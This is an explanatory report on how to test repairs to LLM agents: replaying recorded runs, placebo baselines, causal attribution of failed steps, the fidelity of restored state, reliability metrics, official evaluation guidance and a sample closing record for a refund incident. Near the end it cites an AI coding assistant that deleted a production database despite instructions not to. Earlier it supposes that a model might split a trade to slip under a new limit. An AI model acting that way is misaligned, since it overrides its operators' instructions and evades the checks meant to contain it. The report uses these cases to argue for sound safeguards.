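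### Three ways to replay a run

The failed refund had five steps. The model called the lookup, the lookup returned $120, the model called the payment tool with $120, the tool paid, and the model wrote its closing message. An engineer can replay these steps in three ways:

- **Everything comes from the recording.** Only the ordinary code that connects the model and the tools runs. This shows what happened and can test a change to that code. It can't test a new prompt, a new model or a new payment tool.
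- **The steps before a chosen point come from the recording.** The model receives the $120 record again and then chooses afresh, with live tools. This can test a new instruction to check for recent cancellations. The results vary, so the engineer needs many replays.
- **Only the changed component runs live.** The recorded model output calls the new payment tool with $120. This shows whether the tool refuses the excess payment, but not how often the model would request it.

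The engineer also has to decide where to make the recording. Chawla and Koul note that a record of a tool's input and output leaves out the work inside the tool, such as a database lookup. To test a repair to the lookup itself, the engineer therefore needs a record of what each copy of the database held at the time.

### A trade for 1,000 shares

Chawla and Koul's tool, Chronicle, saves the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision, and lets developers choose which of these steps to run live. They tested it on six small incidents they built themselves, including an invoice in the wrong currency, an email sent to too many people and the deletion of a production file.

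In the trade incident, the agent was asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The repaired trading tool refuses trades above a certain value. To test it, Chronicle replays the first model call from the recording, then runs the tool and the final model call live. The test failed with the original tool, passed with the repaired one, and still passed after harmless edits to the code. Tests of the other five incidents showed the same pattern of results. When Chawla and Koul replayed every step from the recording instead, the tests failed even with the repaired tools, because the recorded responses still contained the unsafe results.

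They then made 192 small changes to the code of the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", to see which the tests would catch. With the tool running live, the tests caught 51, while the fully recorded baseline caught none. Of the 141 changes that the live tests missed, 31 altered details such as a status label, but the tool still blocked the unsafe action. No test built from these recordings could have caught the other 110, because they either altered code that the recorded input never reached or left the tool's decision on that input unchanged.

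One recording covers little of what a repair has to handle. Suppose the limit on trades is $10,000 and somebody raises it to $100,000 by mistake. The tool still refuses the recorded $190,000 trade, so the test passes, but a mistaken trade of $50,000 now goes through. In the benchmark's refund incident, the refund amount comes from the order number, and the repair is a flat cap. A cap that stops a refund of tens of thousands of dollars would not stop a refund of $120 that should have been $90.

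The tests also check only whether the tool refused the recorded action, so a tool that refused every trade would pass. A team should therefore replay successful runs along with failed ones.

The benchmark uses simulated models that always give the same output, so differences between replays were very unlikely. Chawla and Koul found none when they replayed the recordings 20 times. Their results show that replay can test a tool's code against a recorded call, but not how a real model would react to the new refusal. The model might, for example, split the trade into smaller ones that stay under the limit.

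### When the agent makes a call that was never recorded

Once a model runs live, it can make a call that has no recorded response. For example, a new instruction might lead the refund agent to look up the order a second time before it pays, when the recording contains only one lookup. Khatchadourian points out that the experiment needs an explicit rule for handling such calls.

The most cautious rule is to stop the replay when it differs from the original run. SymTrace, from Luan and colleagues, applies this rule before the chosen point, and ActiveGraph has a strict mode that stops at the first difference. The engineer then knows that the agent's behaviour has changed, but not whether the repair works.

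ActiveGraph also has a permissive mode, which makes a fresh call. In the refund case, the second lookup would run the next morning and return $90. The agent might detect the conflict with the recorded $120 and pay the right amount. But on the day of the failure, a second lookup half a second after the first might have returned $120 again. In that case, the replay would make the repair look better than it is, because it mixes responses from two times.

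*Firefly* (2026), which describes a simulator for training and testing agents, uses a third rule. A language model looks for a recorded call with the same meaning as the agent's call, such as one that differs only in the plural form of a search term, and returns its response. If there is none, the agent receives an error. Returning an error avoids made-up data, but the agent then has to deal with an error that the original run didn't contain. The matching has to be strict, since two order numbers that differ by one digit refer to different orders.

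*TVCACHE* (2026) compares the whole sequence of earlier calls, because a write to a database can change what a later lookup returns. If the sequence is new, the program runs the unmatched calls in a copy of the environment saved at the last point that matched. This is usually the best of the four rules for testing a repair, but it requires a saved copy of the environment, and the shop's copy would have to show which database was behind at that moment.

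### How often does the agent succeed with no repair?

A live model can succeed by chance even when every earlier step is the same. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measure this with a placebo. They collected 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office, where agents issued refunds, handled recalls and corrected stock. For each failure, another model chose one step and proposed a different action. The software restored the state before that step, checked that every earlier response matched the recording, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue five times. For the placebo, it did the same with the agent's original action. The effect of the repair is the difference between the two success rates.

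When Canale and Soulis restored failed runs at a random step and repeated the original action, the agents succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. An engineer who did the same would therefore have seen more than a quarter of the attempts succeed without repairing anything. Claude Fable 5.1's corrections led to success in 47.7% of continuations, but only 36.1 points more than the placebo.

One case shows how much the replay's starting point matters. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and failed because the email it sent the customer at step 43 of 44 was incomplete. Seven models each proposed a better email at that step, and all five continuations of each proposal succeeded, compared with one in five for the placebo. Another model changed the refund at step 42 from €2.66 to €12.26, and none of its five continuations succeeded. The placebo at step 42 succeeded three times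 in five, presumably because the agent then wrote a new email. An engineer who made a harmless but useless change at step 42 would therefore probably have seen some successes and might have credited the change.

Five continuations are a small sample for a single case. When two other models told the agent to look up an order at step 34, three of the five continuations succeeded, compared with none for the placebo. That difference could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.17).

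Other studies guard against lucky successes in simpler ways. *VERSE* (2026) counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. That helps, but if agents succeed in 27.7% of replays with no repair, they will still succeed twice in a row at least 8% of the time. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compares each repair with going back and sampling again, which fixed 16% of failures. One of the repairs, sending arithmetic to a calculator, did not do significantly better. *CausalFlow* (2026) runs its repairs when it can, but for web-browsing tasks it uses a language model to predict whether the repair would have worked, which can suggest what to test but does not replace testing.

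### Which step caused the failure?

A change can make a run succeed without correcting the original mistake. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Having the agent read the policy could make the run succeed, but so could correcting the refund amount, even though the agent would still have skipped the policy.

*Causal Agent Replay* looks for the step that caused a failure by changing one thing and running the agent forward many times. An engineer can have the model choose again, force a particular action, replace a tool response, edit the context, or switch to another model from that step on. The method estimates how often runs fail after the change, with a confidence interval, instead of reporting a single success or failure.

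The simplest of these tests has the model choose again at a given step. But this also redraws every later choice, so an early step can seem important when it isn't. Suppose an agent reads a request, decides whether to pay a refund, and calls the payment tool. The decision is wrong half the time, and no other step affects whether the run fails. If the engineer redraws from the first or second step, half the runs fail, because both tests include a new decision. Redrawing from the third step keeps the original wrong decision, so all the runs fail.

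The method therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome. This point-of-commitment rule correctly picks the second step here. The rule finds the agent's last real chance to avoid the failure, which may come long after the original mistake.

In the refund story, this test alone could miss the cause. If the model pays $120 every time it reads the out-of-date record, having it choose again after the lookup changes nothing. Changing the tool response to show one item and $90 turns the failure into a success. The engineer would need both results to see that the failure came from a bad record and a model that always acts on it.

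Some failures occur only when two steps both go wrong. In one of the method's validation tests, each of two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, and the run fails only if both do. Redrawing both lowers the failure probability from 100% to 9%, a drop of 91 points. Redrawing either one while the other stays wrong lowers it by 70 points, so adding the two separate effects gives 140 points, which exceeds the total drop. The method instead uses Shapley values, which average a step's effect over combinations of the other steps being redrawn or left unchanged. The exact answer is 45.5 points for each step, and the method estimated 44 and 45.

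These tests use small artificial models with a cause known in advance. They show that the calculations can recover a known answer, but they are weak evidence about real agents, because a real agent may take dozens of steps that affect one another, and an imperfect grader may have to judge the results. The demonstrations also use mocked tools, and the method doesn't cover real tools with side effects.

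### Copies that agree with one another but not with the original

All these methods assume that the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random in either 5% or 20% of calls. A fixed script made the calls, so no model added variation.

The five restored copies of each saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 of 24 at the higher one. A team that checked its replays only by comparing the copies with one another would have missed these differences.

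The problem was the random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. The saved state included all the visible data but not the program's position in the sequence of random numbers generated from its seed. Each restored copy started that sequence from the beginning, so all five had the same tool failures, which were often different from those in the original run. After Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position as well, all 24 states matched the original. Rerunning the recorded steps from the start also worked, because it used up the same random numbers.

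The final results had been the same all along because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded, so comparing only the outcomes would have missed the problem. It has not been measured whether such differences would affect an agent with a real model.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that restoring a state can fail completely without an error message. In AppWorld, the set of simulated everyday apps, copying saved database files back had no effect until they cleared older copies from the computer's memory. An engineer who missed this would test the repair on the wrong data.

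They therefore ask researchers to publish a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a separate reference run. The reference can be the original run as it continues live, or a run rebuilt from the recorded steps. If a claim depends on exact repetition, the restored and reference runs have to match step by step. If it concerns only a failure rate, their failure rates have to agree within a margin set in advance. For hosted models, it may only be possible to compare rates. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same seed, the responses matched in none of four comparisons, whereas they matched in all 34 on a system the researchers controlled.

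### How closely does a replay have to match?

The answer depends on what the evaluator compares. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian had GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 run each simulated financial case three times. Each model's final decisions agreed across runs 94% to 95% of the time, but its full sequences of tool calls, including arguments and results, agreed only 45% to 52% of the time. In one case, Claude called the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three runs. However, in one run it worded a search differently and found no earlier cases, while in the other two it found a record of 50.

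Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined the same question with old AppWorld runs by a GPT-4o agent. They re-executed the agent's recorded code from all 71 failed runs, without a model, using two methods of controlling randomness. The first used the original settings, including a seed, as far as they could reconstruct them. The second also reset the random-number generator before every interaction. The table shows how many of the 71 replays matched the original with each method.

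| What had to match | Reconstructed settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and test verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Test verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Most of the 26-case gap in the first row came from login tokens whose expiry times differed in the printed text. The gap shrinks to four when only the database and the verdict are compared. One run took too long to finish, so its final state is unknown under both controls. An evaluator who treated all 29 rejected replays in the first column as failures to restore the data would have been wrong about at least 24 of them.

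Ignoring the text is reasonable here because the recorded code runs the same way whatever appears on the screen, but a live model reads that text and may act differently if it changes.

Matching on everything in the first row is not always enough either. In one case, both replays passed all the checks and ended with the same database contents. Liu and Lu then added a password-reset request. The two replays returned the same response but wrote different data, because their random-number generators were in different states. In another test on this case, Liu and Lu logged out with the agent's current login token and then tried an earlier one. One replay accepted the earlier token and the other rejected it. A repair that added a logout could therefore work in one replay and fail in the other. Liu and Lu chose this case to explain the mechanism, so it can't show how common such differences are.

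### When the agent chooses differently

Recorded responses stop being useful once the agent takes a different path. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how quickly this happens with two small Qwen3 models on SWE-bench Verified, the software issues that Bjarnason and colleagues also used. Gonuguntla stopped each run 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt its state by repeating the recorded commands, and let either the same model or the other one continue. The rebuilding worked almost perfectly, with return codes matching the original run for 99.99% of the 11,702 repeated commands.

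After an early switch to the other model, only 3% to 8% of the original run's remaining steps came before the first difference, compared with 34% to 39% after a late switch. Once the runs differed, the recorded responses belonged to a path that the new model hadn't taken.

The same problem arose, to a lesser degree, when nothing had changed. With the same model at temperature 0, the share after an early stop was 74% for the larger model and 27% for the smaller one. Gonuguntla attributes the difference to how the servers ran the two models. So even a replay meant only to reproduce the failure can quickly leave the recorded path.

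These figures somewhat understate how useful the old responses are, because they count any difference in the text of a command, even if both commands do the same thing. The models also solved at most 3% of the tasks in their original runs, so the study is weak evidence about success rates, though it is good evidence about diverging paths. In the study's one test of predicting results from old recordings, Gonuguntla predicted the outcome of each switch from the new model's own earlier run on the same task. The predictions missed all three successes that followed a switch and included two that never happened.

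If a repair changes the model or its instructions, everything after the model's first live choice should also run live, in a restored environment.

### Choosing a replay for each repair

The refund shop could repair its agent in several ways, and each calls for a different test.

| Change | What comes from the recording | What runs live | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment tool refuses refunds above the amount still owed | The call for $120 | The payment tool, with up-to-date order data | The tool blocks this overpayment |
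| The lookup requests up-to-date data | The contents of both database copies | The lookup | The lookup no longer returns this out-of-date record |
| A new instruction to check for cancellations | Every step up to the $120 response | The model and all later steps, many times with and without the instruction | The failure rate has fallen in this situation |
| A new model | Only the customer's request and the starting data | The whole run, many times with each model | The new model handles this request better |

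The last two tests differ because the recorded steps came from the old model. A new model might never reach the point where the test starts, so the test can make it look better or worse than it would be in use.

All four results concern one order. Even with many orders, such tests estimate only how often the agent fails when a record is out of date. Recorded failures can't show how often records are out of date, since the shop saved those runs because they failed.

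A random sample of all the shop's runs would better support a claim about overall performance. The shop could restore each run's starting data and have the repaired agent handle the request from the beginning. Even then, a sample from a quiet month would contain few of the hurried cancellations that a winter sale brings.

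## What may an evaluator claim about an agent's dependability?

After the shop repairs its refund agent, somebody has to report the result to people who did not see the tests. "Works now" is too vague, and a precise figure can mislead them if they think it covers untested conditions. The table matches four claims to the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Overclaim to avoid |
|---|---|---|
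| "We did not see the failure in n runs" | A number of runs fixed in advance, a count of all of them, and a check that would have noticed the failure | "The failure has gone" |
| "The failure rate is below b under these conditions" | Enough different tasks under those conditions to give an upper confidence limit of b | "The agent fails in fewer than b of live runs" |
| "This repair blocks this mechanism" | The failure occurs under the triggering condition without the repair but not with it, and requests that used to succeed still do | "The agent no longer gets refunds wrong" |
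| "The agent is dependable for this use" | A limit on failures and harm set before the test, results for every important condition, an estimate of how often each occurs, and monitoring in use | "The agent is reliable" |

An evaluator can say that a repair "blocks" a failure when the repair is a change in ordinary code, such as making a payment tool reject any refund above the amount owed. A new instruction to the model can only make a failure less likely, so the evaluator should report the failure rates with and without the instruction.

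For the last claim, the shop has to choose its limit before it sees the results. For comparison, aviation's target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

### Can a score measure reliability?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an average success rate hides much of what a user needs to know. They measure four other properties with twelve metrics:

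- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources.
- **Robustness:** whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or users word a request differently.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results.

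For the consistency of outcomes, they run each task several times and calculate its success rate p̂. The task's score is:

$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

The agent's score is the average of its task scores. On a single task, five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. With so few runs, the score tends to be somewhat too high. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2.

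Older scores may not be comparable with these because the formula has changed. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the paper's online companion, the original formula mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of 0. Four readers independently reported the mistake, and the final version uses the formula above.

Robustness is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. If rewording the requests lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 76%, its score for robustness to wording is 0.95. An agent that drops from 20% to 19% gets the same score, so the figure means little without the success rate beside it.

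Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The team ran each model five times on 165 research tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. In separate tests, they reworded each task in five ways, changed data formats, and injected tool faults with a probability of 20%.

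Success rates rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability (the average of consistency, robustness and predictability) rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA, where Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In the tracker's current table, success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87.

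Part of this contrast arises because an agent that fails a task every time is scored as consistent. The least accurate agent in the table has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15, presumably because it failed most tasks every time. A better model that solves some of those tasks in half its runs would score lower on consistency, even though its users would be better off. The flat trend therefore doesn't mean that new agents fail as often as old ones. For a shop that wants to know how often every customer in a group gets the right refund, pass^k is a better measure because consistent failure doesn't raise it.

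Rabanser and colleagues define their tool-fault metric as resilience to infrastructure failures, such as timeouts and malformed responses, and say their tests cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice. Twelve of the 15 agents score at least 0.95, which looks much better than the results from ToolMaze, where corrupted data defeated most attempts. But a stale record with a plausible total is a different problem from an infrastructure failure, so a shop would be overclaiming if it cited a high fault score as evidence that its agent can handle stale records.

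The most relevant safety result for the refund agent is that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation across the models on τ-bench, although the newest models broke rules much less often. A language model judged the violations, so the exact counts are uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

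Their final version also corrects faults in the test software. On GAIA, some agents could find the answers in a file or on a public website. Agents also failed every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet because a software component was missing. They would have failed those tasks again on every rerun, which would have raised their consistency scores.

### Repeats, rewording and faults in one test

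*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines three kinds of variation instead of testing each separately. Agents repeat a task, receive it in different words, and encounter injected tool faults, sometimes all at once. A program then checks the final state of the simulated calendar, booking system, support desk or shop, so an agent can't pass by just saying it has finished.

Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with heavier changes, which included irrelevant details and corrections partway through a request. Half of the runs in each group had injected faults. Agents using GPT-4o showed a similar decline.

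The benchmark has only 20 tasks, each run twice per setting, and both models date from 2024. Some of its conclusions depend on a few runs. Gupta reports that rate limits reduced success the most, with a success rate of 93.75%, compared with 98.75% for timeouts. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is five failures against one. If rate limits and timeouts were equally harmful, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in five.

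The main experiment includes stale data as one of its faults, but under its settings only about 2.6% of tool calls return stale data, and Gupta reports no separate result for them. The experiment therefore can't show how an agent handles stale data, which was the refund agent's problem.

Gupta also advises developers to expect 70% to 80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. The study contains no production data, so this range is a guess. The study supports the claim that rewording lowered the success of two older models on these 20 tasks. Its design is still worth copying, because customers phrase the same request differently while services are failing.

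### What developers test, and what official guidance asks for

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) looked for tests in the public code of 157 agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub in May 2026. It found ordinary software tests in 137 projects (87.3%) and security or safety tests in 95 (60.5%). Only 78 (49.7%) had evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial scenarios that test the agent's own choices, and eight (5.1%) had tests for attacks such as instructions hidden in a web page.

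Dai and colleagues also identify a gap in replay and regression testing of multi-step behaviour. They recommend that every route to a powerful action have a test or replay case, and that this case should fail if somebody removes the safeguard. For the refund agent, an engineer would switch off the payment limit and confirm that the test then reports an overpayment.

These figures cover only tests that developers have published, and companies may keep others private. The figures do not show whether the tests work or how often anyone runs them. The study also does not count how many projects repeat a test, and repetition matters most when failures are intermittent. Published benchmarks are a poor example to follow on this point. Mustahsan and colleagues noted in December 2025 that many still reported a single run per agent with no measure of uncertainty.

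Official guidance asks for more. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from a group of government institutes in ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to:

- run several trials of each test item;
- report standard errors or intervals;
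- expect outputs to vary even at temperature 0;
- record the model version, the provider and all the settings.

It sets no minimum number of trials and leaves evaluators to weigh the number against their budget. Agent evaluations are outside its scope, though it says many of its practices apply to them, and it refers readers to Rabanser and colleagues and to NIST, the US standards institute. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's members were still discussing open questions about testing agents when they met in Seoul in July.

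In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary practices for language models and agent systems. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty and avoid extending benchmark results beyond their intended scope. Researchers at Princeton University responded with reliability measurements that they described as preliminary but in line with reports from the field.

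A second NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider range of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For the shop, the distinction is between performance on the 60 orders in its test and performance on all the orders its customers will place.

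The report also separates inconsistency on one question from differences between questions. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments. They answered any given table question more consistently, but some table questions were much harder than others. An agent with that pattern would tend to repeat its failures on a rerun.

An evaluator needs more than a benchmark to claim that an agent is "dependable for this use." NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft published in August 2026, describes how to assess the real-world effects of AI systems. It notes that many parts of an evaluation have to fit the particular application. For a refund agent, a general score can't replace tests built around refunds.

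### A closing statement for the refund incident

The engineer's "works now" could become a short record like the one below. The versions and results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident | The agent refunded $120 instead of $90 because the order lookup returned an out-of-date record. |
| Versions tested | Model release of 3 November, instructions 41, agent program 3.2, lookup tool 1.8, payment tool 2.5, with the same sampling settings as in live use. |
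| What changed | The lookup now requests up-to-date data. The payment tool now refuses any refund above the amount still owed. |
| Lookup test | We held one copy of the database behind and switched off the new payment limit. With the old lookup, 18 of 20 refunds were wrong. With the new one, 0 of 60 were wrong, each for a different order. |
| Payment test | We sent 40 calls for amounts below, equal to and above the amount owed. The tool refused every call above it and accepted the rest. |
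| Ordinary requests | We ran 140 different requests once each with both changes active. There was one failure, in which the agent refused a refund that was due. |
| Upper limits (95%) | 4.9% wrong refunds when a copy is behind, and 3.3% failures on ordinary requests. |
| Not tested | Long chats with summaries, saved customer notes, a timeout together with a delayed copy, and sale-day traffic. |
| Void if | The model, instructions, agent program, tools or database change, delayed copies affect more than 2% of live runs, or three months pass. |

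The 20 runs with the old lookup show that the test can trigger the original failure. Without them, 60 clean runs might mean only that the delay never took effect. The engineer also switched off the payment limit, because it would have stopped any overpayment and the test could then have passed even if the new lookup still returned old records.

The failure on an ordinary request has nothing to do with stale records, but leaving it out would make the agent look better than it is, lowering the upper limit for ordinary requests from 3.3% to 2.1%. If delayed copies affect 2% of live runs, the two limits together allow an overall failure rate of up to about 3.4%, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. A shop that wants fewer than 1% of refunds to fail can close this ticket, but can't yet call the agent dependable.

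The record expires after three months in case the hosted model changes without notice. It is also valid only if the agent behaves with real customers as it did in the test, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that signs of a test can change a model's behaviour. After the repair goes live, the shop should therefore check a sample of real refunds against the order records.

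### What if thorough testing costs too much?

Few organizations could afford close to the 60,000 coding runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, but short tasks can be cheap to repeat. Gupta's 1,280 runs cost less than $10 in total, and the 480 main runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 12 cents. Long tasks cost far more, and someone still has to prepare the data and write the checks for the results.

The shop can also test more thoroughly where a failure could do more harm. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time might be useful if an employee checks its work, but unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately. For draft replies that an employee reads before sending, a few runs on varied requests may be enough.

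For automatic refunds, the shop can compare the cost of more tests with the loss they might prevent. Suppose it handles 1,000 refunds a day, and stale records cause overpayments in at most 0.1% of them, or about one a day on average. If each overpayment costs $30, the shop loses at most about $11,000 a year. It might pay for a few hundred more runs to lower that limit, but probably not for millions.

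Actions with severe consequences need a fixed check outside the model, because no practical test could show that failures are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. If the assistant's database account had lacked permission to delete, the database would have rejected the command.

A check protects only the routes that pass through it. Dai and colleagues found overlapping routes to similar powers in 152 of their 157 projects. Most of those projects had some form of approval or authorization, but it may not cover every route. The refund limit therefore belongs in the payment service, which every request has to pass through, rather than in the chat program. Even there, it can't stop a refund to the wrong customer if the amount is owed on the order. The shop would need another fixed check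 for that.

### Is retrying enough in practice?

Sometimes a user needs only one success from several attempts. Suppose a coding agent works in a separate copy of a program, and good tests reject every faulty change. A failed attempt takes time and money but does no other damage. If the agent fails 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, three attempts will all fail only 0.8% of the time. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is the right measure for this use.

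The result is very different if the check misses failures. Suppose it catches only half of them:

| Outcome | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 80% | 88.8% |
| Wrong result that the check accepts | 10% | 11.1% |
| Failure that the check reports | 10% | 0.1% |

Retrying almost eliminates the reported failures, but it slightly increases the share of wrong results that reach users, because every retry is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the check. In the refund story, no check reported a failure, so a retry would never have started.

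Retrying is also unsafe if the first attempt may have done something irreversible. If the program can neither reuse the original idempotency key nor confirm that the first request can no longer take effect, it should stop and pass the case to a person.

Where retries are safe, the team should still record every failed first attempt. Suppose a model update doubles the coding agent's failure rate on first attempts from 20% to 40%. If every failure is detected and the agent gets up to three independent attempts, the share of tasks that end in a correct result falls from 99.2% to 93.6%. A team that logged only final results would see a small dip and could easily miss that first attempts had become twice as likely to fail.
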